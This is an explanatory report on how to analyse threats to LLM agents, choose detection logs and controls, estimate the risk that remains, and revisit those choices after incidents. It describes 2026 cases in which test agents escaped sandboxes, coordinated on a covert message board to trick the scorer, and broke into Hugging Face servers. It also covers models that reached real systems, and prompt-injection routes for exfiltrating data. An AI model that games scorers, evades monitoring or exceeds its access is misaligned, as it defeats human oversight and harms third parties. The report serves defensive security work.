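False-alarm rates from benchmarks can be misleading. ADR had no false alarms on Uber's benchmark, but in daily use 49% of the alerts that reached human analysts were false. Another 17% were real detections of harmless activity, mostly by Uber's own security testers, and 34% were real problems. Many of the false alerts came from long, complicated sessions, such as an agent analysing a large body of code. The benchmark result of zero in 260 also doesn't rule out a true rate of 1%, because a test of that size would still show no false alarms about 7% of the time. With 10,000 sessions, a 1% rate would mean 100 false alarms a day.

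A team can catch more attacks if it accepts more false alarms. When Li, Hu and colleagues removed the first screening step, so that the second model investigated every session, the detection rate rose from 67% to about 81%, but false alarms rose from none to two and the cost per task rose by 29%. They kept the screening step because each false alarm at Uber can start an expensive investigation.

### Choosing logs before rules

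The choice of what to log is much more stable than the rules. ATT&CK calls each kind of log record a data component, and all three releases from October 2025 to October 2026 had 106 of them. One kind of record can serve many rules. *Building a Detection Foundation*, by the security consultancy TrustedSec, counts 452 techniques that records of newly started programs can help to detect, and 209 for records of commands. *Baseline for Detection Coverage (MITRE ATT&CK)*, a guide from the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WA SOC), accordingly sets priorities for log sources before it covers the rules that use them.

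CTID has also looked for the smallest set of logs that supports good detection, which is a covering problem like the one for controls. It first scored log sources for one ambiguous technique at a time, but found that this didn't reflect how attackers operate. It now groups the techniques by the attacker's objective, such as controlling a computer through a legitimate web service, and scores the logs for each group.

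Between April and October 2026, MITRE added a net total of nine techniques and sub-techniques to the enterprise matrix. The number of analytics, the specific detection methods inside each strategy, rose by 12. The numbers of mitigations and data components did not change, although MITRE made minor updates to 13 data components.

For the office assistant, the same order of work might produce this plan:

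| Threat | What a rule could look for | What the logs must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | A tool call that doesn't fit the user's request | Requests linked to tool calls |
| Malicious tool descriptions | A description that has changed since the team approved it | A copy of every description |
| Poisoned memory | An action based on an entry that came from an email or web page | The origin of each entry and every use of it |
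| Unsafe code | Code that opens files unrelated to its task | Files and network addresses that the code used |
| Runaway resource use | Spending or repeated calls far above normal | The number and cost of calls |

If attackers start hiding instructions in calendar invitations, the team may need to adjust the first rule, but it already has the logs. Detecting poisoned memory, however, requires a rule that connects two sessions that may be weeks apart. A team that treated it as another injection might not record where memory entries came from, and it couldn't reconstruct this later. Distinctions that matter for choosing preventive controls, such as whether an attack persists between sessions, therefore also matter for choosing logs, while finer differences between techniques mostly affect the rules.

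The team can decide to use monitoring, and choose what to record, fairly early in the threat analysis. After that, more detail about techniques mainly helps it configure the monitoring. This work has no natural end, but it is getting faster. Microsoft says that turning a threat report into detections by hand can take days or weeks, and describes using AI to extract the techniques from a report and compare them with a company's existing rules. Under the stopping test, faster analysis justifies studying techniques that were previously too minor to be worth the time.

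Monitoring can also lead a team to reconsider its preventive controls. Uber added its check on outgoing prompts because people couldn't review all the alerts about leaked keys, and many of the keys had already left the company by the time an alert appeared.

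## Estimating the risk that remains

Once a team has chosen its controls, it still has to decide whether to run the system with them. For that it needs an estimate of residual risk, which is the sum over all threat types of

attempts per year × probability that the controls fail × harm per success

Or, with n, p and h for these three quantities and t for the threat type, R = Σ nₜpₜhₜ.

Published versions of this calculation differ mostly in the names they use. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) multiplies likelihood, impact and the exposure left after controls, then adds up the results for each class of threat. *Belief at Risk* (2026) starts with a risk figure for each category, such as privacy or cybersecurity, and reduces it by the measured effectiveness of the controls, so controls that are 80% effective leave 20% of the risk.

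### What an overall success rate hides

Suppose attackers attack a company's agent 1,000 times a year, and the controls stop 98% of the attacks. These figures are invented, and the controls stay the same throughout the example.

| Threat type | Attempts | Stopped | Successes | Harm per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-produced injections | 900 | 99.5% | 4.5 | $1,000 | $4,500 |
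| Injections tailored to the company | 90 | 90% | 9 | $10,000 | $90,000 |
| Altered payment details | 10 | 35% | 6.5 | $200,000 | $1,300,000 |
| All | 1,000 | 98% | 20 | – | $1,394,500 |

The expected loss is about $1.39 million a year, and 93% of it comes from the 10 rarest attempts.

A team that knew only the overall figures might multiply the 20 successes by the average harm per attempt, $3,800, and get $76,000. That is about one-eighteenth of the right answer, because the $3,800 is mostly an average over attacks that rarely succeed. The average harm per success is nearly $70,000, so a team with good records of past successes could get the total right without separating attacks by threat type, but few teams have such records for a new system.

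The shortcut fails because the attacks that get through most often also do the most harm. The expected loss per attempt equals the average failure probability times the average harm, plus the covariance of the two, which measures how much they rise and fall together. Here the product is $76 and the covariance is $1,318.50.

Splitting a threat type leaves the estimate unchanged if its parts all have the same failure probability or all do the same harm, because the covariance between failure probability and harm within the type is then zero. For example, if invisible text and Base64 text lead to the same harm, the team needs only their combined failure rate. Much of the detail in threat taxonomies is therefore unnecessary for estimating residual risk too, as long as attackers keep using the same mix of techniques.

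### Attackers who move to the weakest point

The mix of attempts may change. If all 1,000 attempts moved to altered payment details, the controls would stop only 350. Successes would rise from 20 to 650 and the expected loss would rise to $130 million, even though no control had become less effective.

That is an extreme case, since some attackers lack the skill for payment fraud and the company would presumably switch the agent off long before the 650th success. But even if only 10 of the 900 mass-produced attempts became payment fraud, the expected loss would nearly double to $2.69 million. The overall share of attempts stopped would fall only from 98% to 97.4%, so someone watching that percentage could easily miss the change.

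Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026), in *MATRA*, build this behaviour into a method for assessing agents. They first list what an attacker has to achieve, such as manipulating the model and then getting data out. For each goal, they use the likelihood of the easiest route. The attacker needs to achieve every goal, so the overall likelihood is the lowest of these values. They then combine this overall likelihood with a rating of the impact.

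They applied the method to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, in a scenario where a customer hides instructions in a support email to steal other customers' records. The risk was 9, or "very high". Running the agent's commands in a sandbox without network access blocked one way of getting the data out, but the risk stayed at 9 because the agent could still email the records or put them in the address of an image that the user's messaging app would fetch automatically. A list of permitted email recipients and a check that removes such image addresses from replies together reduced the risk to 3, although the injection remained just as likely to work.

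The summing formula would have shown the sandbox reducing the risk, because the sandbox would have stopped the attackers who used that route. Which method is right depends on how easily attackers can change routes. Van hamme and colleagues use expert judgement on coarse scales, so the drop from 9 to 3 doesn't mean that expected loss fell by two-thirds. They also acknowledge that looking only at the easiest route may understate the risk when several moderately likely routes interact.

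### Controls that share a weakness

If several controls act on the same threat, the formula needs the probability that all of them fail on the same attempt. Multiplying their separate failure rates gives this probability only if the failures are independent. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if the failures are independent, but in 10% of cases if the safeguards always fail in the same cases, which would make nine of them redundant.

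For two controls with failure probabilities p₁ and p₂, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* gives the joint probability as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two controls' failures. When ρ is zero, only the product p₁p₂ is left.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured joint failures of controls that check an agent's actions before they run. The test set contained 560 actions that the controls should have blocked. One control was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were LLM judges.

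| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Actual joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two LLM judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one LLM judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Both judges missed the same action nearly five times as often as the product of their miss rates would suggest, a correlation of about 0.43. For the rules and the judge, the product was about right. The rules were less accurate than a second judge, but adding them gave more protection because they missed different actions.

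Combining different mechanisms seems more likely to avoid the problem than combining judges from different suppliers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some support for mixing suppliers, since it found that models from the same developer, or built on the same architecture, are more likely to share errors. But it also found more shared errors among more accurate models, and Yang found no clear benefit from mixing suppliers among the judges with reliable records.

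Even then, the 1.3% is not a safe figure to put into the formula. In Yang's test, no attacker adapted to the controls, and one who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. The rules also missed 52.9% of the actions on a set of cloud and identity tasks they weren't written for, even though no attacker was trying to evade them.

Improving one control can also leave the joint failure rate unchanged. Yang added rules for cloud systems, which reduced the rule set's miss rate by 20%, but the new rules caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. A team that multiplied the controls' separate miss rates would have wrongly concluded that residual risk had fallen.

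The most reliable remedy is to test the controls together. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* tested attacks against a complete stack of seven safeguards. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more attacks succeeded than separate tests of each layer had predicted. The stack also refused 83% of harmless requests in one test, against a prediction of 60%, so separate tests can understate both the risk that remains and how often the controls refuse harmless requests.

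### Where the inputs come from

Failure probabilities usually come from a red team's test attacks, and they depend heavily on the test. In *RATION*, Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) tested a control that limits an agent's tool calls. On the hardest of four benchmarks, it reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5%. On the other three, it brought the rate down to 1.4% or less. The estimated residual risk would therefore be more than ten times higher if a team used the hardest benchmark rather than any of the others. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the guard model that cut attack success to 3% let through 19% of attacks from a second automated method, although that method had only a thirtieth of the search budget.

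The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. One of Yang's judges often referred doubtful actions to a human. It missed 1.4% of the actions it should have blocked if a referral counts as stopping the action, and 9.8% if it doesn't. The lower figure applies only to a company where somebody reviews the referrals well.

Small samples add more uncertainty. If a red team tried payment fraud 20 times and succeeded 13 times (65%), the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 41% to 85%. With 10 attempts a year, the expected loss from payment fraud could be from $0.8 million to $1.7 million. The team would need hundreds of tests to confirm the 0.5% failure rate for mass-produced injections, but it has little reason to run them, because even doubling that rate would add only $4,500 to the expected loss.

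Counts of attempts usually come from logs and incident reports, which omit attacks that nobody noticed. Estimates of harm come from past incidents where the costs are known and from expert judgement where they aren't. Errors in the three inputs multiply, so if each could be three times too high or too low, the estimate for a threat type could be wrong by a factor of 27.

### Published models and their results

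*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models that use much the same formula. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the probability of success and the damage per success. The paper is about how much AI helps cyberattackers, not about attacks on LLM systems, but the inputs are similar.

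They worked in three stages:

1. They estimated the risk without AI. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper on the method, this stage relies on historical frequencies, incident reports and expert review.
2. They estimated how AI would change each factor, given its scores on two hacking benchmarks. For one scenario, nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates, discussed their disagreements and then gave new ones, a procedure known as a Delphi study. LLMs playing the role of experts also produced estimates, which made it practical to cover all nine scenarios.
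3. They ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from its estimated range and multiplies them. The result is a range of possible annual damage instead of a single figure.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available at the time increased the estimated risk. No single factor explained most of the increase. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. The LLMs predicted less total risk than the experts did. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet, and publish them partly so that experts can see where they disagree.

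The disagreement over quantities affects how a team should use its time. Dividing a threat list by technique mostly improves estimates of failure probabilities. If the number of attempts and the harm are much less certain than those probabilities, a team would often learn more by finding out how much a fraudulent payment would cost it.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) models the agent's own losses one session at a time. Fixed rules score each action on features such as how hard it would be to undo and how much it could affect. An action that only reads data scores zero because there is nothing to undo. The model combines these scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of an insurance policy to estimate the probability and size of a claim. It calls for a review or a sandbox only when the expected saving at least equals the cost.

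On 1,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, this policy reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. It reviewed 18.8% of sessions, while a panel of AI reviewers had to review 51.3% for the same protection. However, the dollar losses are modelled from scenarios based on public incidents, not taken from insurance claims. The risk score was also only modestly good at ranking sessions by danger, scoring 0.637 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The result is better evidence for reviewing selectively than for any particular dollar figure.

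Some models produce a score instead of a dollar figure. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) multiply five factors, including the frequency and severity of an attack, and divide by the effectiveness of the controls. They define effectiveness as the probability of a catastrophe without the controls divided by the probability with them, and calculate both probabilities from a model of how an attack progresses from compromise to detection, containment or disaster. In their simulation of a warehouse robot, the controls reduced the probability of a catastrophe from about 77% to 51%. The final risk score, 2,563,283, looks precise but has no unit. Karim and colleagues say such scores are for comparison only, so a team could use them to rank controls but not to decide whether the robot is worth the risk.

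### Who uses the estimate

Whoever approves deployment has the most direct use for an estimate of the remaining risk. *Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues, 2024) presents an early risk assessment process for LLMs, adapted from an OWASP method for ordinary software. The process scores likelihood and impact from 0 to 9 and multiplies them. The organisation then mitigates the risk, transfers it to someone else or accepts it. *Toward a Unified Security Framework for AI Agents* (2025) adds a fourth option, avoiding the risk, which can mean not deploying the system.

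Estimates can also guide an agent while it runs. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* uses the estimate to rank the actions that the rules already permit and to help decide which ones a person should review. The estimate can't authorise an action that the rules forbid, which seems sensible given how uncertain the inputs are.

Regulators and developers may use the estimate in a safety case. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, in which a developer identifies hazards, models risk scenarios and evaluates its mitigations. In industries such as aviation, developers have to show that a product stays below the regulator's maximum level of risk. The report warns that a safety case may cover only some of the risks. The residual-risk formula also leaves out threats that nobody has listed, and splitting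 the known threats more finely doesn't add the missing ones.

Insurers need the estimate to set prices, but they have little experience to base it on. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, argue that data on past claims will always lag behind, because the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. They recommend basing prices on test scores and the system's specifications and safeguards. Several of the contributors work for insurers, including one that specialises in AI, so they have a commercial interest in a larger market. According to the paper, most of the current exposure is in older policies that don't mention AI and whose premiums don't account for it.

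Among the 1,430 combinations of threat and insurance product that Leung and colleagues examined, insurers claimed to cover 243, excluded 91, left 127 unclear and took no public position on the other 969. A company can't treat the availability of insurance as a sign of which risks are largest, because cover doesn't closely follow the frequency of incidents. Leung and colleagues cite a companion study of 3,054 public AI incidents, which found none caused by model drift, a gradual loss of accuracy as real data changes. Insurers claim to cover model drift in seven products, but they claim to cover deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat in the incident data, in only three.

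For some threats, insurance is a poor substitute for changing the system. No product in the study expressly covers or excludes the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and outside communication. Leung and colleagues conclude that it calls for "controls, not coverage", because the weakness is in how the customer has set up the agent. Similarly, in Xu and colleagues' model, more accurate premiums left the largest losses unchanged, and only intervening before the agent acted reduced them.

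Insurers are also exposed to weaknesses that their customers share. According to Trout and colleagues, over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a given year. The expected total is $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer will pay about ten claims in a typical year. If they all come from a flaw in the same model, it will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. Each customer's residual risk is the same in both cases, but the second could bankrupt the insurer. Leung and colleagues found no product that covers losses accumulating across customers in this way.

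### When the estimate changes the defences

An estimate of residual risk can change the choice of defences. It may lead developers to remove a tool, narrow a permission or decide not to deploy the system, and each of these mitigates risk. The claim under test treats choosing defences and estimating residual risk as separate uses of threat analysis, but they overlap in these cases.

Suppose the agent in the worked example brings in $1 million a year, and $300,000 of that depends on its payment tool. Without the tool, altered payment details can no longer make the agent pay the wrong account.

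| Option | Benefit | Expected loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the agent with payments | $1,000,000 | $1,394,500 | −$394,500 |
| Run the agent without payments | $700,000 | $94,500 | $605,500 |
| Don't run the agent | $0 | $0 | $0 |

A team using the $76,000 estimate would keep the payment tool, because removing it would cost $300,000 and save at most $76,000. Separating the three threat types reverses that decision. The coverage table alone could not have reversed it, because it doesn't show how much a threat costs or how much a tool is worth.

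The team doesn't need a precise estimate to make this choice. Payments are worth keeping only if the expected number of successful frauds is below 1.5 a year, and even the bottom of the red team's confidence interval implies about four. More red-team tests of the same kind are therefore unlikely to change the decision. The figure of ten attempts a year is worth checking, though, because if there are only two, the team should keep the tool.

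Attackers might switch to other attacks once the tool is gone. If the 10 displaced attempts became tailored injections, they would add only $10,000 to the expected loss. If all 1,000 attempts did, the expected loss would be $1 million. That is more than the agent's remaining benefit, so the team would do better not to run the agent.

Dung and Mai argue that if safety techniques for potentially catastrophic AI systems tend to fail together, developers should build and deploy such systems more cautiously. Evidence of shared weaknesses could therefore change the decision about what to deploy, even if the choice of techniques stays the same.

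The control that Du and colleagues tested automates a version of this feedback. It tracks how many tool calls an agent makes, how many of its actions change data or contact outsiders, and how much text it processes. If any of these exceeds the level for 95% of similar past tasks, the system holds the next call and asks the agent to reconsider. This can catch an attack made of individually permitted steps, such as restarting a service repeatedly until nobody can use it. The counts are only a rough substitute for risk, because the system doesn't convert them into expected harm.

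So the claim holds better for a fixed list of filters, sandboxes and similar controls than for a list that includes giving up a tool or the whole system. More detail about the size of the losses can still change the choice from the longer list. Detail that changes neither the failure rates nor the harms can't affect the choice from either list through the estimate.

Some estimates affect no decision. If payments brought in $3 million a year, the team would keep them whether the expected loss was $76,000 or $1.39 million. Unless an insurer, a regulator or someone else would act on the difference, the better estimate would have no decision value. The same is true of a risk figure that a team calculates after management has promised the launch date and ruled out changes to the product.

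## Reopening the analysis after incidents and system changes

A team's choice of controls depends on the system it analysed, the controls available and its evidence about them. When one of these changes, the team may have to redo part of the analysis. AI developers had to do this several times in 2026 after their models behaved in ways they had not planned for. Their published accounts describe what they learned and which controls they changed.

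### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents in sandboxes meant to keep them off the internet, and switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents escaped the sandboxes and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

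OpenAI let the independent evaluator METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research study the agents' records. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned "message board" to help one another cheat on the test, and 700 joined the attack, which involved no outside attacker. The most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

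OpenAI had seen parts of this earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents using a shared internal service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. After the service crashed on 4 July, the security team blocked the weaknesses it knew about, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. Tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

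The early July repair dealt with particular techniques. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the leaders of that response did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. In terms of a coverage table, they had details about one row but were missing the row for agents on separate tasks pooling their work.

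The three questions for deciding whether to split a threat would have pointed towards that row. Messages outlived the task of the agent that wrote them, so the shared service acted as an unplanned persistent memory. The service could also reach the internet, which the agents were not supposed to do. But this is easy to see afterwards, and someone would first have had to think to ask the questions about a service for installing software.

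### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI described its revised safeguards in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The table lists the main changes for its most capable ("frontier") models, based on the detailed Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

| Area | Change | New kind of control? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Training without live internet access, behind three layers of isolation | No, stricter sandboxing |
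| Monitoring | Coverage of all internal use of tools | No, wider monitoring |
| Halting | A central system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order | Partly, since staff could already stop runs |
| Review | A safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release | No, a rule about decisions rather than a control on a threat |

Most of this is stricter use of controls that OpenAI already had. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that the guardrails on its released products would have detected that the agents' behaviour was unsafe. If so, the test lacked one useful control only because OpenAI had left it out.

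Using existing kinds of control more strictly can still take a lot of computing power and delay work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. OpenAI also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned run. A team that counted only new kinds of control would miss most of the computing power and delays that resulted from the incident.

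The central halt system is the closest to a new control. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as connecting every research workload that runs a model. If the system itself fails, it stops the models' output, so a fault can't leave them running unsupervised.

A second incident suggests how much the halt system might help. On 20 September, after the first round of hardening, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a configuration error. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the job. A 35-second halt would shorten only the time between deciding to stop and stopping. If staff spent most of those hours deciding, clearer rules about when to stop would help more. OpenAI had already published such a rule in August. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show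 within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers. It also had its strongest models attack the new sandboxes. According to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the models found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These were new versions of problems OpenAI had known about since July. They affect how OpenAI should build its sandboxes, but not whether it should use them.

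Safety cases are a different sort of change because they concern the evidence for going ahead. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues, but treats full safety cases as an aspiration.

### Anthropic's incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own evaluations. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. A configuration error had left an outside partner's test environment connected to the internet, so the models reached these systems without breaking out. Their instructions had described a simulation with no internet connection. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a later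 search found four models that had reached the open internet, all in evaluations built by the same partner.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concludes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic moved its riskiest cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation and added a classifier that blocks escape attempts before the tool call runs. It also asked its partners to check that the sandbox is sealed before every evaluation.

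Two of its other requests to partners are more unusual. It asks them to confirm that each task can be solved, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false. These measures remove circumstances that may lead a model to exceed its limits, but they don't block attacks.

OpenAI's data support the request about solvable tasks. The July evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Checking that tasks are solvable is probably the best example in these incidents of a new control that follows from a new threat, since a team that lists only outside attacks would have no reason to add it.

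Anthropic was already working on security before July, having begun a company-wide effort in April that moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It says the effort did not cover evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Because its analysis had left out this part of the system, a more detailed breakdown of the threats to the other parts would not have helped.

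The rules Anthropic set out in August also make isolation the default. Cybersecurity evaluations should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the model being tested. Anthropic says it follows the same rules internally. It allows exceptions because some evaluations need the internet. For those, it plans to work with the outside evaluator to check whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its limits.

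OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their limits on internet access, although OpenAI's agents had broken out and Anthropic's had been connected by mistake. This supports the view that different causes can lead to the same control. But the causes did affect the other changes, since OpenAI had to secure shared services and Anthropic needed rules for its partners.

### Deployed products and OpenClaw

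The changes to ordinary products have been smaller. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had fixed the security flaws that US and British government testers found when they examined its products from end to end. Uber added a filter to outgoing prompts after finding leaked passwords and keys, a known problem. Neither change required a new type of control.

MITRE looked for patterns across several incidents in its investigation of OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Van hamme and colleagues also studied. As Sundar (2026) explains in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, the team matched each incident to techniques in ATLAS and diagrammed the order in which the techniques occurred. It then identified "chokepoint techniques", the ones that attackers rely on. The title also mentions new techniques, so the team added to the threat list while working out which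 entries deserved attention first.

In the announcement, Sundar invites security researchers to help extend ATLAS and develop tools and guidance for defenders, but recommends no particular controls. The obvious use of a choke point is to put a control there.

### Limits of the published accounts

These cases are few, and most come from two companies testing unusually capable models with safeguards switched off, which is very different from running a customer service agent. The two companies also wrote most of the accounts, chose what to disclose, and have an interest in presenting their repairs as adequate.

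The study by METR and Redwood Research is a partial exception. Neither took payment from OpenAI, but the study was limited almost entirely to 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI had set, and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned repairs. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, readers objected that the scope was too narrow, that OpenAI could redact the report, and that the investigators could not query the main model involved. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how the company began letting four outside organisations assess its safeguards and monitoring from inside the company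 in November.

Nobody has tested what a more detailed threat analysis before July would have changed. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but the delay may have had more to do with how it handled alarms than with its threat list. Public cases are also a biased sample, because when a detailed analysis prevents an incident, there is usually no incident report.

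The incidents are therefore weak evidence about how often more detail changes the choice of defences, but better evidence about which events make an old analysis unreliable, because the accounts show assumptions failing. Five kinds of event seem to justify reopening an analysis.

### A new tool or permission

OpenAI's move from research to internal use of a model shows how much permissions matter. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. When employees start using the same model for real work, the model can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk and then relies more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring.

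Suppose the office assistant gains a tool for booking travel. Its approval step holds only outgoing email, so an injected instruction could now buy a ticket without the user seeing anything. Before switching on the tool, the team should:

1. List what the tool can read, change or send, and what the services behind it can reach.
2. Find the rows where this makes a new harm possible.
3. Split those rows and fill in the cells for the new part.
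4. Extend an existing control to any uncovered part, or add another control.

Here the fourth step probably means requiring approval for purchases. The team doesn't need to look again at rows that the tool doesn't affect.

### New persistent memory

Memory should include any place where one session can write something that a later session or another agent can read. It may be a service nobody thinks of as memory, as with the message boards in OpenAI's systems. For the office assistant, it could be a shared folder or the notes field of a calendar.

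The team should list these places, record who can write to each one, and trace what the assistant does with what it reads from them. The team can then plant a harmless instruction in one session and check whether it affects another session. If it does, the team needs to add a row for that store, unless an existing row has the same marks. The team should start logging before the store goes into use.

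### A new control, or a large change in cost

This event needs no new threat analysis. The team adds a column or changes a cost, then solves the covering problem again. The team can ignore a new control that covers nothing extra and costs more than the one it would replace.

It helps to record how much less work a defence would have to take before the choice changed. After the office assistant's team split poisoned memory into two rows, the covering set that took the least work used the filter and signed tools, which take five weeks, instead of privilege separation, which takes nine. If a new product reduced the work for privilege separation to four weeks, the set with the least work would include it, but a reduction to seven weeks would not change the choice.

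Running costs also matter. If monitoring uses a fifth as much computing power as the agent, making it cheaper to run could matter more than making it cheaper to install.

### A failed test of a control

A test may fail because of a mistake in the settings or a weakness in the control itself. The team should first find out which, then check every other row that depends on the control and every other control that depends on the same component. OpenAI now aims for network controls that still work if an attacker compromises one workload or one supporting service.

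If the weakness can't be fixed quickly, the team should use the measured success rate when it compares controls. In the earlier example with invented costs, the filter costs $156,000 a year when familiar attacks cause 70% of the expected loss. Privilege separation costs $60,000 plus the losses it doesn't prevent, so it is cheaper only if it stops more than 76% of the $400,000 loss. The example assumed 80%, so a test result of 79% would not change the choice, but a result of 70% would.

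After the repair, the team should repeat the failed test. OpenAI did something similar in July 2026, when it replayed situations in which a model used inside the company had misbehaved. New monitoring caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. But a replay only tests whether the old failure still occurs. The early July repair might well have passed a replay, yet the agents found another route within a day of restarting. The team should therefore also have a capable tester look for new routes, as Anthropic asks its partners to do before an evaluation.

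Moving to a more capable model is a good reason to rerun these tests, even if the tools and permissions stay the same. If the controls still pass, the team doesn't need to change the table.

### An incident that fits no row

The team should reopen the analysis after a near miss, as it would after any other incident, because the lack of harm may have been luck. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI's policy is to investigate failures of its safeguards whether or not they cause harm.

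1. Describe the incident by how it began, how long its effects lasted and which permission it used.
2. Compare it with the existing rows. If one fits, correct that row's marks instead of adding another.
3. If none fits, add one broad row and fill in its cells.
4. Search old alarms and logs for earlier cases that people recorded under another name.
5. Choose the controls again, and split the new row only if the stopping test justifies it.

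The fourth step matters because different people may see different parts of the same problem. An internal OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, more than a month before the leaders of the July response began work. Whoever maintains the table therefore needs to hear about odd behaviour even when the staff on duty decide a test can continue.

### New techniques and regular reviews

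Most news about attacks fits none of these five events. A new way to hide text in a web page, for instance, may require an update to a filter or a monitoring rule, but not a new choice of controls. Incidents at other companies usually deserve a short check. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the office assistant's team could check whether its sandbox relies on a shared service that can reach the internet. The assistant has only one agent, so the team doesn't need a row for cooperation between agents.

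A regular review is useful because teams can overlook a small change in permissions. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI must revise its risk reports when further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. The article also reports that OpenAI has committed to considering an update at least every six months for its most capable models. A small team could use the same interval just to check whether any of the five events has happened unnoticed.
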